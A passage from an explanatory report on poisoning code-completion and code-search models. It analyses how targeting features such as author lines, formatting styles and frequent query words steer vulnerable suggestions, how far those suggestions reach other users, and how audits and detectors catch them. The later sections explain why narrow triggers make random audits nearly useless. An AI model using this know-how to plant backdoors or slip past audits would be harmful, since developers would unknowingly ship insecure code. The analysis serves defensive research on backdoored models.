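| Model poisoning, old SSL version | 35 | 80 | 30% |
| Model poisoning, too few rounds | 36 | 10 | 78% |

A developer who saw ECB as the data-poisoned model's first suggestion would almost certainly not be the intended victim. Leakage would have to fall from 22.0% to about 0.25% for half the affected files to belong to the target.

In the fifth row, the attacked model suggests the old SSL version first in 80 outside files, whereas the clean model would have done so in about 300. The attack therefore removed about 220 insecure suggestions outside the target while adding about 33 inside it. For the data-poisoned models, subtracting the clean rates changes little.

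The model poisoning figures depend on very small rates. The 0.3% for ECB is rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.25% to 0.35%, which puts the target's share between 51% and 60%. A popular completion model might also serve a million outside files with the trigger context. At a rate of 0.3%, 3,000 of those would get the bait, and the target's share would drop to about 1.2%. An attack that looks precise in a test on a few hundred files can therefore still affect mostly other users once the model is widely used.

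An attacker who cares only about her victim may not mind if other users' code also becomes less secure. This doesn't harm her directly, but more users may notice the problem.

### A targeted test without outside files

Aghakhani and colleagues added Sugar Tensor's author line to every poisoned file for the path traversal bait. They also included the unaltered base files, which showed the secure call without the line. Then they tested the 350-million-parameter model on the usual 40 prompts with the author line inserted.

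An attack counted as successful on a prompt if any of 50 completions contained the bait. After one pass, the three attacks succeeded on an average of 80.83% of prompts. After three passes, the rates were 75% for the attack in ordinary code, 70% for the one in docstrings and 45% for the one that masked part of the bait. The researchers report no success rate for the same prompts without the author line, or for any other files outside the target.

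Without that comparison, the trial cannot show that the attack was targeted. The untargeted versions of these attacks had reached 80%, 80% and 77.5% on the same prompts with no author line. A model unaffected by the author line could therefore have produced results much like the first two. The secure examples may have taught the model the condition, but they came from only ten base files, compared with 160 poisoned files.

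Aghakhani and colleagues offer one piece of indirect evidence about leakage. Their targeted attacks did slightly less damage to the model's general programming ability, which they attribute to the narrower trigger. On a standard set of 164 programming problems, the model poisoned by the attack in ordinary code solved 15.24% when the attack was targeted and 14.01% when it was not. The difference is about two problems, which is too small to be strong evidence about leakage. Running the original 40 prompts through the targeted models would have tested for leakage directly.

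### Coding style as a targeting feature

The formatting style used in *Poison with Style* is a much broader feature than an author line. In the test on missing input validation, the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code for 90.9% of prompts in the chosen style and 5.8% of the others. The original model's rate was 3.4% for both, so poisoning raised the rate for the other prompts by only 2.4 percentage points.

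However, the "other" prompts and the secure training examples both contained unformatted code, so the model could have learned to respond to this particular style or to tidy formatting in general. The test did not include developers who use a different formatter, so the 5.8% may not apply to them.

Leakage varied greatly with the choice of style. The researchers repeated the attack with five Python styles and tested it on synthetic scripts. The results for two of the weaknesses were as follows.

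| Style used as the feature | Command injection, styled and unformatted | Cross-site scripting, styled and unformatted |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 84.6% and 48.4% | 88.5% and 43.8% |
| Google | 84.1% and 54.3% | 95.6% and 43.4% |
| Facebook | 80.2% and 48.4% | 95.6% and 43.2% |
| PEP 8 | 84.1% and 52.2% | 93.0% and 42.7% |
| Yapf | 93.0% and 24.4% | 94.1% and 17.7% |

*Share of prompts for which the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code. The original model's rates on unformatted prompts were 18.1% and 20.9%.*

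The yapf trigger spilled over least to unformatted code, which the researchers attribute to yapf being the most distinctive of the five styles. Unformatted code probably resembles the other styles more often, which would make the boundary between formatted and unformatted code harder to learn. Style made little difference for path traversal, where rates on unformatted prompts ranged from 12.8% to 13.7%, all below the original model's 29.3%.

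Even the Yapf trigger extended to similar formatting styles. When the researchers randomly changed some of Yapf's settings, the rate at which a smaller model omitted input validation fell only from about 97% to about 91%. A company with its own variant of the style would still be affected.

A broad feature does not always cause more leakage into files without it. In 15 tests comparing the Yapf formatting style with a fixed phrase, the phrase leaked more in eight, the style leaked more in five, and two were tied. In the input validation test, the phrase's leakage rate on prompts without the feature was 13.2%, more than double the style's. The bigger problem with a style is the number of other users' files that already have it.

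Nobody has measured that share for Yapf. *Poison with Style* reports that more than 4.7 million people use formatting plugins, such as those for Black and Yapf, in one popular editor, but does not break this number down by style. It also finds that most leading Python projects enforce a style, again without separating the styles.

If 5% of the 10,000 outside files in the earlier example use Yapf and the rates for missing input validation apply, the attack would affect about 45 of the 50 target files and 455 of the 500 outside files that use Yapf. The model would also write vulnerable code in about 550 of the other 9,500 outside files, although the original model would have done so in about 320 of them anyway.

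### Frequent words in code search

In code search, an attacker may need a broad trigger. A neural code search model takes a request in plain language and ranks existing snippets by how well they match. To poison the model, an attacker links a word in the request to a marker in the code, so that vulnerable snippets with the marker rank higher whenever somebody searches with that word. The word determines whose searches the attack affects, much as a trigger context does in code completion.

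Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Neural Code Search*, chose their target words from the 20 most frequent in the descriptions that accompany the training code, such as "file" and "data", leaving out words like "the" that search tools usually discard. They argue that rare words seldom work because the attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples, and few descriptions contain a rare word. They also tried grouping the descriptions' words by topic and taking the top words from each group, but three-quarters of the resulting words were the same.

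A broad query word widened the attack's reach, but the marker in the code had to be specific. The researchers started with snippets halfway down the ranking for searches containing "file". Markers tailored to that word moved them to the top 21% on average. Markers that were common in code for both "file" and "data" left them at 49%, almost where they had started. These broader markers gave the model little to learn from, and Rubel's group suspects something similar about very common comments.

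Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MT4DP*, give another reason for using frequent words. The attacker does not type the searches, so an association with a rare word would seldom take effect, even if the model had learned it perfectly.

This helps the defender by narrowing the list of possible triggers. Chen and colleagues' detector starts from frequent words in search requests. It replaces each one with a rarer synonym or a blank, then checks how much the ranking changes. A large change suggests that the model was responding to the word itself rather than the meaning of the request.

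The signal is weak, however. In a preliminary test with 100 pairs of requests, snippets moved by an average of 100.8 places in a poisoned model's ranking and 86.9 in a clean model's. The clean model's ranking moved too because changing a word in a request changes the results even without poisoning. The finished detector's precision averaged 19.45%, so about four in five of its warnings were false. Its average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of poisoned requests it finds, was 27.32%, compared with 9.39% for the best earlier method.

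### What breadth does to detection

In code completion, a broad feature is easier to come across by chance. If a feature occurs in a share *p* of files, a random audit of *n* files includes it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The GPL line appears in 0.13% of files (*p*), so an audit of 1,000 files has a 73% chance of including at least one file with it. But the model will suggest the bait only if the file also has the trigger context. The table combines the licence frequencies with the 0.58% of files that render web pages, assuming the two are independent. The figures come from different collections, so they show only the rough scale.

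| What a file must contain | Chance of at least one in 1,000 files | Files needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Apache licence | Almost 100% | 35 |
| Apache licence and page rendering | 38% | About 6,300 |
| GPL line | 73% | About 2,300 |
| GPL line and page rendering | 0.8% | About 400,000 |

An auditor who finds such a file still has to run the model on it and recognise the suggestion as insecure. Random audits are therefore nearly useless against an attack that combines a narrow feature with an uncommon trigger context.

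Auditors are more likely to detect an attack if they insert the trigger context themselves, as researchers do in their tests. The chance of detection then depends only on how common the targeting feature is in the audited files and how often the attack succeeds. With the GPL line as the feature and a success rate of 64%, an audit of 1,000 files has about a 56% chance of producing at least one insecure suggestion. The list of security-sensitive choices worth inserting is fairly short, whereas a targeting feature could be almost any text.

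Leakage makes poisoning much easier for an auditor to detect. The data-poisoned GPT-2 suggested ECB first in 22.0% of files without any targeting feature, so an auditor who tested ten such files with the trigger context would have a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. The model-poisoned version did so in only 0.3%, so the chance would be 3%, and she would need about 1,000 files to reach 95%. A single ECB suggestion would be evidence of poisoning because the clean model never ranked ECB first. The old SSL version would be much weaker evidence because the clean model sometimes suggested it too, so the auditor would have to compare rates with those of a model she trusts.

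Ordinary users may also notice a broad attack. If each insecure suggestion had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a report, there would be an 89% chance of at least one report from the roughly 2,225 files affected by the data-poisoned ECB attack in the earlier example, and a 6% chance from the 67 files affected by model poisoning. The reporting rate is hypothetical, and a report might not expose the attack, because developers already expect some bad suggestions.

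Testing a model only on other users' files can miss an attack that still works on the target. Schuster and colleagues applied the fine-pruning defence to the Pythia models poisoned with the SSL bait. In files without a targeting feature, the rate at which the model suggested the old SSL version first fell from 11.7% to 1.3% for the data-poisoned model, and from 3.3% to zero for the model-poisoned one. In the target's own files, both models still suggested it first about a third of the time after fine-pruning.
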